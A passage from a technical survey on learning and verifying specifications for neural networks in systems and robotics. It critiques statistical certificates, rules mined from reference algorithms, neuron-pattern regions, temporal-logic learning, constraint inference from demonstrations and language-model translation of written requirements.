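ε = √(ln(1/δ)/(2*N*))

For 50,000 data points and 95% confidence, ε is 0.55 percentage points, so Jin and colleagues conclude that a rule with a measured accuracy of 97% has a true accuracy of at least 96.45%.

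However, their definition of accuracy counts a data point as an error only if it lies inside the rule's box and has the wrong label. The error rate is the number of errors divided by all 50,000 points, so every point outside the box counts as a success. A rule that covers 100 points and is wrong on all of them has an error rate of 100/50,000, or 0.2%, so its measured accuracy is 99.8% and its certified accuracy is 99.25%.

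An engineer needs to know how often the rule is right when it applies. Measuring this requires new data from inside the box, and there is much less of it. If 100 new points all satisfy the rule, Hoeffding's inequality certifies an accuracy of only 87.8% with 95% confidence. For the accuracy bounds of 1,000 such rules to hold at once with the same confidence, each bound may have only a 0.005% chance of being wrong, and the certified accuracy drops to 77.7%. Hoeffding's inequality is loose when there are no errors. An exact calculation gives 97.0% for one rule and 90.6% for 1,000 rules, both well below 99.25%.

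The certificate's definition also explains why every rule on the radio task passed a check of its certificate, although the rules together were wrong more often than right. For this check, Jin and colleagues draw 100 random subsets of the test data and see whether the rule reaches its certified accuracy in nearly all of them. The set they use to make the rules is twice the size of the test set and has about 90,000 data points here, so ε is about 0.4 percentage points at 95% confidence. A rule that covers well under 0.4% of the data can be wrong every time and still pass, so filtering by this check would remove none of the bad radio rules.

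A second flaw is that AutoSpec uses the same data to grow the tree and to certify its rules, although the inequality holds only for a rule chosen before anyone looks at the data. If the labels were coin flips and the tree gave every example its own leaf, no rule would make an error on that data, but each would be right only half the time on new data. The appendices discuss several limitations but don't correct for this one. The remedy is to set aside some data for the certificates and count errors only inside each box.

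### Taking rules from older algorithms

Many networks replace algorithms that engineers have used and debugged for years. *Specification Generation for Neural Networks in Systems* (Chaudhary, Lin et al., 2024) treats such algorithms as references for acceptable behaviour. Its method, SpecTRA, needs only records of what the references did, so it also works without their source code.

Chaudhary and colleagues' first application is Pensieve, a network that chooses video quality. A player downloads video in 4-second chunks, and Pensieve picks one of six bitrates for each chunk, between 300 and 4,300 kilobits per second (kbps). A higher bitrate looks better but takes longer to download, and playback stops if the buffer of downloaded video runs out. They use two references. One chooses a bitrate mainly by how full the buffer is, and the other, called model predictive control, plans several chunks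 ahead.

SpecTRA proceeds as follows:

1. Divide each input dimension into equal parts, here 100, and keep the cells that contain enough recorded decisions from every reference.
2. For each of these cells, list every output that any reference chose. If the list contains all possible outputs, drop the cell, because the references exclude nothing there.
3. Group nearby cells with similar lists and draw the smallest box around each group. The rule for that box allows every output listed for any cell in the group.

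Suppose there are 4 seconds of video in the buffer, and one reference always picks 300 kbps while the other picks 300 or 750 kbps. The rule then allows 300 and 750 kbps and forbids the four higher bitrates.

Ideally, SpecTRA would find the set of boxes with the smallest total volume that meets three conditions. The boxes together must cover a given share of the kept cells, each box must cover at least a minimum share (1% in the experiments), and no rule may allow more than a given number of outputs. A smaller volume is better because a box drawn around a group of cells also includes other inputs, where the rule restricts the network without any evidence. Finding the best set exactly would take too long, so SpecTRA uses a standard clustering algorithm and finishes in under 30 seconds.

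For Pensieve it produced 30 rules based on the buffer and the last three download times. One sensible rule allows only 300 or 750 kbps when the buffer holds 4 to 5 seconds and the last three chunks were all slow to arrive. Other rules look odd on their own, such as one that forbids 1,850 kbps but allows 1,200 and 2,850. But all 30 rules apply at once, and a broader rule forbids 2,850 in the same situations. The rules make more sense together, so an engineer can't review them one at a time.

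Chaudhary and colleagues score the rules by support and confidence. Support is the share of recorded decisions that at least one rule covers. Confidence is the share of covered decisions that satisfy every rule covering them. It is the same as precision in AutoSpec. The table gives both scores on test data for the references, including BBR and Cubic, which control how fast a computer sends data over a network.

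| Reference | Support, SpecTRA | Confidence, SpecTRA | Support, expert rules | Confidence, expert rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer-based | 96% | 100% | 1% | 99% |
| Model predictive control | 59% | 87% | 7% | 84% |
| BBR | 74% | 81% | 1% | 38% |
| Cubic | 79% | 79% | 7% | 42% |

The learned rules cover far more decisions than the experts' rules. The comparison is rough because the experts wrote requirements about sequences of decisions, which Chaudhary and colleagues had to convert into rules about single decisions. Still, the hand-written rules used for the same two applications in the 2023 verification competition covered none of the references' recorded decisions.

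Three of the references often break rules derived from their own behaviour, which is more worrying. Model predictive control breaks the rules in 13% of the decisions they cover. The extra inputs inside the boxes are a likely cause.

### What the rules revealed about Pensieve

Chaudhary and colleagues checked three sizes of Pensieve with α,β-CROWN, allowing ten minutes per rule.

| Pensieve network | Rules verified | Rules violated | Timeouts | Confidence on test data |
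|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 5 | 20 | 5 | 99% |
| Original size | 2 | 22 | 6 | 97% |
| Large | 1 | 28 | 1 | 98% |

The large network satisfied the rules in 98% of the test decisions they covered, but it violates 28 of the 30 rules, because a rule counts as violated if the network breaks it on even one input.

Some of those inputs may be impossible. The rules restrict only the buffer and the download times, and the verifier lets Pensieve's other inputs, including the measured download speed, take any value within their observed ranges. A 4-second chunk at 4,300 kbps contains about 17,000 kilobits, so if it took 10 seconds to arrive, the speed was at most about 1,700 kbps. But the verifier can combine a 10-second download with a much higher speed. A counterexample with that combination would be spurious, like the impossible pair of distance readings in the memory example.

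Chaudhary and colleagues describe two violations by the large network, which they found with a gradient search. In the first, the buffer is well filled and only the latest download was slow, but Pensieve drops to 300 kbps, while the buffer-based algorithm can pick 1,850 kbps. In the second, only one chunk is waiting and the previous download was slow, but Pensieve selects 4,300 kbps, while the buffer-based algorithm picks 300 kbps. The second is more serious because playback would probably stop.

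The rules only forbid outputs, so they can't detect when a network avoids outputs they allow. According to Chaudhary and colleagues, other researchers found in 2020 that Pensieve systematically avoided 1,200 and 2,850 kbps, and improved its performance by restoring those bitrates. All 30 rules allow 750 kbps, so a network can satisfy every one of them without ever choosing 1,200 or 2,850.

### A rule that a good controller has to break

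SpecTRA's second application is Aurora, a neural network that raises or lowers the rate at which a computer sends data. SpecTRA uses BBR and Cubic as references. Because Aurora's output is a continuous number, Chaudhary and colleagues reduce it to whether the rate goes up, goes down or stays the same. SpecTRA found a single rule, under which the rate must change whenever recent network measurements fall within a wide box.

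α,β-CROWN timed out on this rule for all three versions of Aurora. Chaudhary and colleagues take the timeouts as a sign that current verifiers find such rules difficult. But the rule itself is faulty. Aurora's output changes continuously with its input, so if the network raises the rate at one point in the box and lowers it at another, then somewhere on the line between them its output is exactly zero. This violates the rule. Only a controller that always raises the rate throughout the box, or always lowers it, can satisfy the rule, and the box contains at least 96% of Aurora's recorded inputs.

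This behaviour is one of Aurora's known faults. In 2021, researchers found that in certain conditions it kept lowering its rate until it reached the minimum, even though the network connection was excellent. A controller that did this in all conditions would still pass the proof. Only a requirement that covers several decisions in a row can rule out the fault.

The references don't always follow the rule either. It is the only rule for this application, so a confidence of 81% for BBR and 79% for Cubic means that they kept their rate steady in about a fifth of the decisions it covers. Most likely, they changed their rate in every recorded decision in some of the cells, and the box around those cells included many situations where keeping it steady is normal. Measuring support and confidence on Aurora's own decisions would not have revealed the problem. Both are close to 100% because a continuous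 output is almost never exactly zero in a sample.

Even an accurate description of the references may be the wrong requirement. People replace older algorithms with networks because the networks perform better on average, and if a network does better by making a choice that neither reference makes, the rules forbid the improvement. Chaudhary and colleagues therefore call their rules "guidance rather than strict requirements", and say that networks should copy some of the references' behaviour and avoid the rest. They use two references so that the rules don't simply copy the weaknesses of one. Adding more references would make the rules more permissive, but would also leave fewer situations in which all the references avoid the same output.

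The rules are therefore most useful for finding decisions that a person should review. An engineer who sees Pensieve request the highest bitrate with an almost empty buffer can tell that the network is wrong. If the network's choice looks better than the references', the engineer can delete the rule.

### Rules based on the network's own neurons

Proofs about small neighbourhoods of known images rarely apply to new images. *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (Geng, Le and colleagues, 2022) measured the largest single-pixel difference between pairs of handwritten digits of the same class. Even for the most similar pairs, it was well above 0.05, the largest radius in the 2021 verification competition. Proving robustness at that radius around every training image would therefore cover none of the test images.

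They instead define a region by a pattern of active and inactive neurons. For each digit, they run its training images through the network and record which ReLUs are active. The pattern requires a neuron to be active if it is active for at least a share δ of the images, and inactive if it is inactive for at least that share. The remaining neurons can be in either state. An input follows the pattern if every neuron with a required state is in that state.

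Take the earlier example *f*(*x*) = ReLU(*x*) − ReLU(*x* − 1), and suppose the network classifies an input between 0 and 2 as "high" if *f*(*x*) is at least 0.5. The training examples 1.2, 1.5 and 1.9 all activate both neurons, so the pattern is "both active", which describes every input above 1. For these inputs *f* is exactly 1, which proves that they are all classified as high. However, the pattern leaves out the inputs from 0.5 to 1, which the network also classifies as high.

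The choice of δ sets the size of the region. These are the results for the digit 1:

| δ | Test images of 1 that follow the pattern | Test images of other digits that follow it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1,124 of 1,135 (99%) | 8 |
| 0.99 | 959 (84%) | 0 |
| 0.95 | 456 (40%) | 0 |
| 0.90 | 126 (11%) | 0 |

A lower δ puts more neurons into the pattern, so fewer inputs follow it. Geng and colleagues used Marabou to prove that, at δ = 0.99, the network classifies every input that follows the pattern for 1 as a 1, however far the input is from any training image. They also proved that no input can follow the patterns of two different digits at this setting. At δ = 1, for any two patterns, they could construct inputs that follow both.

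They then combined patterns with ordinary robustness. They took seven images of digits for which the competition's tools had found counterexamples, and tried to prove robustness only for altered images that also follow the pattern for the right digit. With δ = 0.99, they proved all seven cases at a radius of 0.05 and six at 0.3. On small colour photographs, with δ = 0.9, they proved three of seven cases at ten times the original radius, checking only one wrong label for each. The networks are no more robust than before, since they still misclassify the counterexamples. The new claim doesn't cover those images because they don't follow the pattern.

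A pattern also describes what the network does, which may not be what it should do. One can find out whether the network answers "1" for a particular image by running it. The proof doesn't establish whether the image really shows a 1. The evidence for that comes from the test data, where none of the 8,865 images of other digits followed the pattern. If future images resemble the test images, one can be 95% confident that at most about 0.03% of images of other digits will follow it.

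The pattern is good enough to use as an alarm. A system could accept the answer "1" when the image follows the pattern and otherwise ask a person to check, although that person would also have to check 16% of the images that really are 1s.

At δ = 0.99, 78% of test images across all ten digits follow the pattern for their labelled digit, and in 24 cases an image follows the pattern for a different digit. Geng and colleagues show examples of these conflicts and argue that the labels are wrong, because a person would read the digit as the network does. They may be right about the examples they chose, but a person has to decide, because a network that had learned a wrong idea of a digit would have an equally consistent pattern for it.

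### Searching for the smallest pattern

Many neurons in a pattern contribute nothing to the proof. In the example *f*, dropping the requirement on the first neuron doesn't change the region, because the second neuron is active only above 1, where the first is always active too. Dropping the requirement on the second neuron would let in *x* = 0.2, where the output is only 0.2. The pattern "second neuron active" is therefore minimal, meaning that the proof fails if any remaining requirement is dropped.

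Geng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications*, compare three ways to find such patterns:

- Coarsen frees one neuron at a time and asks the verifier whether the proof still works. If it doesn't, the neuron goes back into the pattern.
- StochCoarsen frees a random group of neurons at once, which takes far fewer calls to the verifier.
- OptAdvPrune first collects altered images that the network gets wrong. It keeps only the neurons whose required state differs from their state on at least one of those images, and calls the verifier at the end.

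They tested these methods on a digit classifier with four layers of 256 neurons. For the digit 1, they started from the pattern with δ = 0.99:

| Method | Neurons in pattern | Calls to verifier | Test images of 1 that follow it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original pattern | 745 | 1 | 70.1% |
| Coarsen | 491 | 745 | 98.6% |
| StochCoarsen | 559 | 27 | 93.7% |
| OptAdvPrune | 630 | 18 | 85.5% |

StochCoarsen achieves most of the improvement with less than 4% of Coarsen's calls. Even Coarsen's pattern may not be truly minimal, because a neuron stays in the pattern whenever the verifier reaches its limit of five minutes. (The starting share of 70% is lower than the 84% in the 2022 paper for the same digit and δ. The two papers may have used different networks.)

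Geng and colleagues estimate that the regions grew by a factor of up to a billion. As with the lidar quadrotor, volume is a poor measure of the improvement, because in 784 dimensions, one for each pixel, a box becomes a billion times larger if each side grows by 2.7%. The share of new images that follow the pattern is a better measure.

In *Maximal Robust Neural Network Specifications via Oracle-guided Numerical Optimization*, Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen (2023) also look for the largest region a verifier can prove, but define it by changes to the input. Their regions can allow more change in some directions than in others. A numerical optimiser enlarges them while a verifier checks each attempt.

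Enlarging a region makes a proof cover more inputs, but it also makes the region less useful as a requirement. The largest region in which the network always answers "1" is the set of all inputs to which it answers "1", and a proof about that region holds for every network, even a bad one. Coarsen moves towards this limit because it stops only when the proof fails. The pattern with δ = 0.99 included no test images of other digits, but a larger region might. Engineers who use a minimal pattern should therefore count the images of other classes that follow it, as well as those of the right class.

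For large networks, the evidence for patterns is still only statistical. Geng and colleagues estimated patterns for the last layers of VGG-19, an image classifier with 8,192 neurons in those layers, but no verifier could prove anything about these patterns. On average, each pattern covered about 40% of its class's training images. The researchers then altered images that followed the pattern until the network misclassified them, making 100 versions of each. None of these versions followed the pattern. But the attacks aimed only to change the network's answer. An attacker who knew the pattern could also try to keep the neurons in their required states, and without a proof, we can't rule out that this would work.

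## Learning requirements on behaviour over time

A fault like Aurora's builds up over many decisions, so an engineer needs a requirement on a whole run to rule it out. Temporal logic is a precise language for writing such requirements, and researchers have found several ways to learn them.

### Three formulas and their robustness

Linear temporal logic (LTL) describes a run as a sequence of steps. It adds G ("always"), F ("eventually"), X ("at the next step") and U ("until") to the usual "and", "or", "not" and "implies". Signal temporal logic (STL) also allows measured quantities and time limits. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues count both among the most useful ways to specify what a robot should do (*Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, 2026).

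Let *d* be a car's distance from the nearest object, *r* its distance from its destination and *p* its distance from the nearest pedestrian ahead, all in metres, and let *v* be its speed in m/s. The table gives three typical requirements and how well one drive meets them.

| Requirement | Formula | Decisive moment in the drive | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always stay at least 2 m from everything | G (*d* ≥ 2) | Smallest distance is 3 m | 1 |
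| Get within 1 m of the destination in 60 s | F[0, 60] (*r* ≤ 1) | Closest approach is 0.4 m | 0.6 |
| Whenever a pedestrian is within 20 m, slow to 1 m/s within five seconds | G (*p* ≤ 20 → F[0, 5] (*v* ≤ 1)) | Pedestrian at 12 m, lowest speed in the next five seconds is 1.5 m/s | −0.5 |

The robustness value is positive if the run satisfies the formula and negative if the run violates it. A condition such as *d* ≥ 2 has the value *d* − 2. "Not" reverses the sign, "and" takes the smaller value, and "or" takes the larger. "Always" takes the smallest value over the period, and "eventually" takes the largest. "If A then B" means "not A, or B", so the third value is the larger of −(20 − 12) and 1 − 1.5.

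If the value of every condition changes by less than the magnitude of the robustness, the verdict stays the same. But the robustness can be in different units in different cases. If the pedestrian had been 19.8 m away, the robustness would have been −0.2, which is a distance in metres, while −0.5 is a speed in m/s. Engineers therefore have to decide how many metres count as much as 1 m/s.

A directed search for violations can use robustness as its target, and a verifier can use it too. ReLUs can compute the maximum or minimum of two numbers, as in the attention bounds, so one can attach the robustness calculation to an unrolled closed loop and try to prove that the combined network's output is always positive. With a decision every 0.1 s, unrolling the loop over five seconds of response time requires 50 copies of the policy, and the proof covers only the sampled moments.

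### Fitting formulas to labelled runs

Specification mining, which Seshia and colleagues recommended, began in software engineering. For physical systems, *LTLf Learning Meets Boolean Set Cover* (2025) distinguishes methods that fit the numbers in a given formula from those that also search for the formula. According to Neider and Roy's survey *What is Formal Verification without Specifications?* (2025), most research on STL assumes a particular structure or looks only for time intervals.

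Fitting a number in a formula is simple when people have labelled runs as acceptable or unacceptable. Suppose the formula is "slow down within *τ* seconds of a pedestrian appearing". The car took 2.1, 3.4 and 4.6 s in the acceptable drives, and 5.8 and 7 s in the unacceptable ones. Any *τ* from 4.6 up to, but not including, 5.8 fits these labels equally well.

Some methods also learn the formula's structure by filling in a flexible template. *From High-Level Communication Requirements to KPIs via Conformal Signal Temporal Logic Learning* (2026) describes a template that selects conditions, joins them with "and" or "or", puts "always" or "eventually" in front, and joins the results again. The sign of the robustness shows whether a run satisfies the formula, and the goal of training is for that sign to match the run's label.

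Roy and Huang (2026), in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, instead let the learner choose which runs a person should label:

1. Start with about ten labelled runs and list every formula up to a certain size that agrees with the labels.
2. Take the smallest formula as the current guess and pick a rival from the list.
3. Find a run on which the two disagree and ask for its label. If no such run exists, the two are equivalent, so drop the rival.
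4. Remove every formula that contradicts the new label, and repeat until no distinguishable rival remains.

In their example, a robot must deliver each object before it picks up another. At one point the learner's guess is that every pickup must be followed by a delivery. The learner presents the user with a run that fits this guess, with two pickups and then one delivery. The user rejects the run, which refutes the guess.

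Roy and Huang tested the learner on 36 target formulas, with five random seeds each, and it found an equivalent formula in all 180 trials. Including the initial sample, it needed an average of 16.2 labels when any sequence of events was allowed and 12.5 when the sequences had to be possible in a given environment. But they simulated the teacher by evaluating the target formula, so its labels were always correct, and they gave the learner the target's size to within one symbol. The formulas also have to be short, since one search with a limit of nine symbols generated 31.4 million candidates and took 70 s and 3.4 GB of memory.

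A real teacher sometimes mislabels a run, and a single wrong label would remove the correct formula from the list. *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty* (2026) mentions earlier work that tolerates some mislabelled runs by treating the search as an optimisation problem.

The result is an ordinary formula, which a program can translate into a finite-state machine for a verifier. However, Roy and Huang's formulas describe finite runs, and the same formula can mean something different when a run never ends. On an endless run, "always eventually charging" requires a robot to keep returning to its charger. On a finite run with at least one step, both this formula and "eventually always charging" require only that the robot is charging at the last step. In one experiment, the learner returned the second formula when the target was the first. The recordings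 would not help an engineer who wants a proof for unlimited time choose between them.

### What safe runs cannot show

Often all the recorded runs are acceptable, because collecting unsafe ones could mean crashing cars. Suppose engineers have fifty safe drives with a top speed of 12 m/s, and fit the formula "speed is always at most *c*". Every *c* of 12 or more agrees with the data. The learner is usually made to choose the tightest limit, 12 m/s, because otherwise it could choose one so high that it forbids nothing.

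If the drives are exchangeable, meaning every order is equally likely, and no two have the same top speed, then the fastest of 51 drives is equally likely to be any of them. The next safe drive therefore has a 1/51 chance, or about 2%, of breaking the rule. By the same reasoning, there is a one-half chance that at least one of the next fifty safe drives will break the rule.

These numbers measure how often drivers exceed 12 m/s. They would be the same whether the car skidded at 12.5 m/s or stayed stable at 25 m/s, so they don't show whether 13 m/s is dangerous. The rule may also be too loose, because it allows 12 m/s past a school even if the drivers reached that speed only on open roads.

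Three kinds of evidence could settle the question:

- Violations. An unsafe drive with a top speed of 13 m/s would put the limit between 12 and 13, provided that speed was the cause. If the road was icy, the drive may have been unsafe at 10.
- Queries. An engineer can ask an expert whether a drive that differs only in its top speed would be acceptable. If the limit is somewhere between 12 and 28 m/s, four such questions narrow it down to 1 m/s.
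- Stated rules. A legal limit of 50 km/h is 13.9 m/s. Physics can supply a rule as well. The car in the shield example needs *v*²/10 metres to stop, so if the driver can see 20 m ahead, the limit is 14.1 m/s, ignoring reaction time.

Knowing what the drivers wanted also helps. If they were all in a hurry, had open road ahead and still never exceeded 12 m/s, something was probably limiting their speed.

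### Inferring constraints from demonstrations

Inverse constrained reinforcement learning turns that last argument into an algorithm. It assumes that an expert maximises a known reward while obeying an unknown constraint, and looks for rewarding behaviour that the expert avoided. The basic procedure trains a policy to maximise the reward, then trains a classifier to distinguish the states this policy visits from those the expert visits. It treats the states that only the policy visits as forbidden, retrains the policy under this constraint, and repeats.

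Training such policies can require unsafe exploration or examples of unsafe behaviour. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) avoids both by simulating behaviour in a learned model. The method first uses the expert's runs to learn how the system moves. It then takes short stretches of those runs, changes the actions slightly and predicts what would have happened. If the altered stretch would have earned more than the expert's, the method treats it as a violation and trains a network to give it a positive score. Training also keeps the scores of the expert's own states at or below zero and near the boundary.

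If the expert is optimal, an altered stretch that earns more than the original must break a constraint. Otherwise the expert could have followed it, continued in the best permitted way and earned more overall, so the expert would not have been optimal. The comparison has to include the value of the state at the end of the stretch, because a car that accelerates towards a wall gains time only briefly.

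Real experts are not optimal, and both the model and the end values are estimates. The result also depends on the assumed reward. If the drivers kept to 12 m/s to save fuel and the reward counts only travel time, the method will wrongly infer that they were obeying a speed limit.

In four simulated mazes, Zhang and colleagues compared the learned forbidden region with the true one. The overlap (the area in both regions divided by the area in either) averaged 0.707, versus 0.425 for ICSDICE, an earlier method that also used possibly unsafe runs. They marked the 15% of points with the highest scores as forbidden, so the result doesn't show how accurate the boundary at a score of zero is. An engineer wouldn't know what share of a new environment is unsafe, and so wouldn't know what percentage to mark.

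On five simulated robots, policies trained with the learned constraint had 34.6% to 96.8% fewer violations than those trained with ICSDICE. The largest reduction was from 87.5 to 2.8 violating steps per 1,000, but a rule meant to forbid violations should leave none. In the maze with a disc-shaped obstacle, a planner using the learned constraint spent 8% of the time inside the obstacle, while one given the true obstacle never entered it.

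A verifier can handle such a constraint by including the learned network in the query and proving that its score never exceeds zero on any reachable state. Verification is simpler if the engineer already knows the form of the constraint, because only the limit has to be learned and the result is an ordinary "always" formula. For a robot that had to keep its position above −3, Zhang and colleagues recovered a limit of −2.98 from a single expert run. For another robot with the same limit, they obtained −2.05, which would forbid much of the permitted space near the boundary.

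### The learned constraint depends on the vehicle

Even with perfect data, the learned region may not be the one the expert intended. In *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) show that inference from safe demonstrations recovers the states from which failure is inevitable, not only those where it has already happened.

A car travelling at 10 m/s, 5 m from a tree, will hit it if the car needs 10 m to stop. Safe demonstrations contain neither the collision nor this earlier state. Qadri and colleagues prove that an expert who avoids only the collision and one who avoids every state that leads to it have the same best policies, so their demonstrations cannot reveal which set they were avoiding. The researchers also learned constraints from about 200 demonstrations each from an agile and a less agile simulated car. The forbidden region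 was larger for the less agile car, as the theory predicts, although the obstacle was the same.

This matters when engineers reuse the constraint. A car that brakes twice as hard needs only 5 m to stop from 10 m/s, so a constraint learned from the slower-braking car would make a verifier reject a safe controller. A constraint learned from the harder-braking car would allow the slower-braking car to be 7 m from the tree at 10 m/s, when a crash is already unavoidable. Verifying over a long enough horizon would reveal the crash, but checking only the next step would not.

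More demonstrations from the same vehicle can make the region more accurate but don't remove this dependence. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) reduces the number of demonstrations needed by choosing start and goal states for which the expert's route should be most informative. Qadri and colleagues suggest separating the obstacle from the vehicle's limits by learning a constraint from each of several vehicles and keeping only the region that all the constraints forbid.

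### Learning from comparisons and corrections

People often find it easier to choose the better of two runs than to specify a limit on behaviour. *Safe and Optimal Learning from Preferences via Weighted Temporal Logic* (2025) starts from a formula written by an expert and learns a weight for each part, so that preferred runs get higher robustness. The method removes parts of the calculation that cannot affect the result and takes logarithms, which turn products of weights into sums. A standard optimiser can then find the best weights.

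Suppose a formula requires a car to keep its distance and arrive on time, and a drive's score is the smaller of its two weighted margins. Drive A has a distance margin of 1 m and arrives 8 s early, while drive B has a distance margin of 3 m and arrives 2 s early. With both weights set to 1, A scores 1 and B scores 2. If people prefer A, multiplying the distance margin by 4 matches that preference, because it raises A's score to 4 and leaves B's at 2.

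Both drives satisfy the formula before and after the change, because a positive weight never changes the sign of a margin. Preferences therefore cannot override the safety requirement, but comparisons also add nothing to the yes-or-no requirement that a verifier checks. Someone who prefers a drive at 11 m/s to one at 13 m/s may find both acceptable. The method was tested on robot navigation and on predicting the final order of Formula 1 races, and an expert still had to write the formula each time.

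Corrections can contain more information because they explain what was wrong. Learning from corrections is close to combining partial human specifications with feedback, which Kohli and colleagues called for in 2019. In Roy and Huang's experiments, the simulated teacher could also give hints, such as "something required is missing" or "every pickup must be followed by a delivery". When the learner narrowed its search using correct hints of the first, vaguer kind, it needed 10% fewer labels with unrestricted runs and 16% fewer in the environments.

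Wrong hints were harmless if they only changed the order in which the learner compared formulas. If the learner used them to exclude formulas, it found the target formula in only 54% to 74% of runs. The final formula still matched every label, so the mistake could not be detected from the labelled data. A hint should therefore influence the choice of questions, and a person should confirm it before the learner uses it to exclude formulas.

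### Translating written requirements

Laws, manuals and safety standards already contain many requirements, which a language model can also translate into formulas. *NeuroSTAR* (Saha, Woodlief and colleagues, 2026) prompts several models for a formula and converts each answer into a finite-state machine. It compares the machines to find runs that one formula allows and another forbids. It then checks these runs against the original text and returns the results to the models, which revise their formulas. The process repeats until the formulas converge or the system reaches a limit.

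Before any revision, four models produced formulas with the same meaning for 86.7% of inputs on a common benchmark, whose sentences average nine words, but for only 25% of Virginia's driving laws, which average 273 words. After revision, 89 of the 106 laws that Saha and colleagues reviewed had a formula that met a necessary condition for being correct. Those formulas may still be wrong, and formulas that match across models may reflect the same wrong interpretation.

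Some texts have no single correct translation. "First go to A, then proceed to B and stay there" may or may not forbid visiting B before A. Saha and colleagues also found that 76% of the test items in one benchmark appeared word for word in its training data, so high scores on it are weak evidence.

STL is harder because the numbers have to be right too. "Within half an hour, climb above 10,000 ft at 200 knots or more" becomes

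F[0, 1800] (altitude > 3048 and speed ≥ 102.89)

in seconds, metres and metres per second. Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ReasonSTL*, trained a small model to use a calculator and a unit converter for such steps. Its formula matched the reference for 51% of English requirements and 47% of Chinese ones. When people checked 100 examples in each language for meaning, they accepted 53% and 51%. Claude Opus 4.7, a much larger model from the first half of 2026, reached 53% and 49%. Newer models may do better, but at these rates an engineer has to check every formula.

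A translated formula can be well formed and still have the wrong meaning, so a verifier can run on it without catching the mistranslation. *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (Schön, Banse and colleagues, 2026) replaces free text generation with questions that have fixed answers. This makes translation practical on a robot with little computing power, but the meaning still has to be checked. A good way to check it is to show a person runs that satisfy some candidate formulas but not others, since a person can judge a run without reading temporal logic.

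### When a network decides whether a term applies

Checking a formula also requires a way to determine when its terms are true. For "speed is at most 12", the program compares two numbers. For "pedestrian present", the only practical test on a camera image may be another neural network. In a neuro-symbolic specification, people or a learning program supply the logical structure, and neural networks evaluate some of its terms.

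Suppose a network *N* returns a positive number when it detects a pedestrian in an image. The response requirement becomes

G (*N*(image) > 0 → F[0, 5] (*v* ≤ 1))

An "if … then" statement is true whenever its first half is false. If *N* misses every pedestrian at night, the formula is true of all night drives, even if the car never brakes. The verifier would correctly answer "verified", but the proof would be vacuous because the requirement never applied.

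The effect of an error depends on where the term appears. In the first half of the formula, a missed pedestrian weakens the requirement, while a false detection makes the car stop unnecessarily. In a requirement such as "eventually park in an empty space", a false detection of an empty space is the dangerous error, because parking in an occupied space can then satisfy the formula. Similarly, if a constraint network in Zhang and colleagues' experiments fails to mark part of an obstacle as forbidden, a robot proved to meet the requirement could still drive there.

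The worst arrangement uses the same detector in the policy and the specification. If the detector misses a pedestrian, the car does not brake and the specification does not require it to, so verification does not catch the failure.

If the environment model records where the pedestrians are, the formula should use those positions and treat the detector as part of the system to be verified. A missed pedestrian then produces a counterexample. Seshia and colleagues suggest requiring a minimum distance from every object, which avoids the term "pedestrian" but can't express a rule that applies only to people.

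When the formula has to rely on the detector, the engineer can test for vacuity by using the verifier to try to prove that *N* is never positive. If that succeeds, the original proof is vacuous. But a single pedestrian detected in daylight makes the test proof fail, so the engineer should repeat the test separately for night, rain and other conditions. The engineer still needs labelled images to measure how many pedestrians *N* misses. If *N* misses 2% of them, those may all be people in dark clothing whom it misses in every frame.

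### Verifying a learned requirement on a learned policy

Even when the formula is right, proving that a policy satisfies it can be much harder than proving that the policy avoids a fixed set of states. The standard method pairs every state of the closed loop with every state of the formula's finite-state machine. Marzari and colleagues report that the combined system can be exponentially larger than the original, and they consider exact verification intractable for policies with many inputs or long horizons.

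One can verify some formulas, such as the pedestrian rule, by adding a timer to the state. The timer starts when a pedestrian is within 20 m and the car has not yet slowed, keeps running even if the pedestrian moves away, and resets when the speed falls to 1 m/s. The requirement is then that the timer never exceeds five seconds, which reachability tools and barrier functions can handle in principle. But each such rule adds a dimension to the state, so a list of learned rules may add many.

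A second difficulty is that a learned formula may be correct only in the environment where the program learned it. In one of Roy and Huang's environments, a simulated taxi can deliver a passenger only after a pickup, so "eventually deliver" and "eventually pick up and then deliver" are equivalent, and the learner may return either. If developers later let the simulator register a delivery without a pickup, a policy could satisfy the first formula with an empty taxi.

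The errors from learning the formula and verifying the policy also don't combine into a useful bound. If a learned formula agrees with a person's judgement on 60 independent random runs, we can be 95% confident that it misjudges at most 5% of runs from the same distribution. Even if a verifier then proves that every run of the policy satisfies the formula, more than 5% of those runs could be unacceptable, because they come from a different distribution. Training the policy to satisfy the formula may even lead it to the cases where the formula is too permissive.

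Random testing is a poor way to find these cases. A faster version of Roy and Huang's method, which compared only three rivals at a time, returned 135 wrong formulas in the environments. Up to 300 random tests of each formula exposed only 21 of them, and the formulas that passed misjudged at most 0.2% of random runs. A policy could still exploit one of those rare runs on every trip.

People can instead judge runs of the finished policy, which tests it against what they want without relying on the learned formula. As with the recorded transitions for a learned environment model, if 299 runs from the conditions of use are all acceptable, there is 95% confidence that at most 1% of runs under those conditions are unacceptable. This doesn't provide the certainty that a proof was meant to give.

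## Checking the whole claim before relying on it

A finished claim about a network that acts over time usually combines a proof about the network with measurements and assumptions about everything around it. A mistake in any of these can make the conclusion wrong, even if the verifier works perfectly. A reviewer can check the claim in six steps:

1. Write out the complete claim, including the environment model, the control period and the horizon.
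2. Mark each part as proved, estimated from data or assumed.
3. Test every estimated part on fresh data from the system that will be deployed.
4. Look for rules that never apply and for states that the proof doesn't cover.
5. Change the environment model and run the verification again.
6. Monitor the assumptions while the system is in use.

Passing this review doesn't amount to certification, because regulators set their own rules of evidence.

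### A claim written out in full

Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, prove that a car in a crosswind never leaves the road. At each step the wind changes by at most 1 unit, and the position sensor is off by at most 0.25. A network receives the latest sensor reading *s* and the previous one *r*, and outputs a change in the car's sideways velocity. The network has to satisfy one condition whenever both readings are within 3.25 of the centre:

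|*N*(*s*, *r*) + 2*s* − *r*| < 1.25

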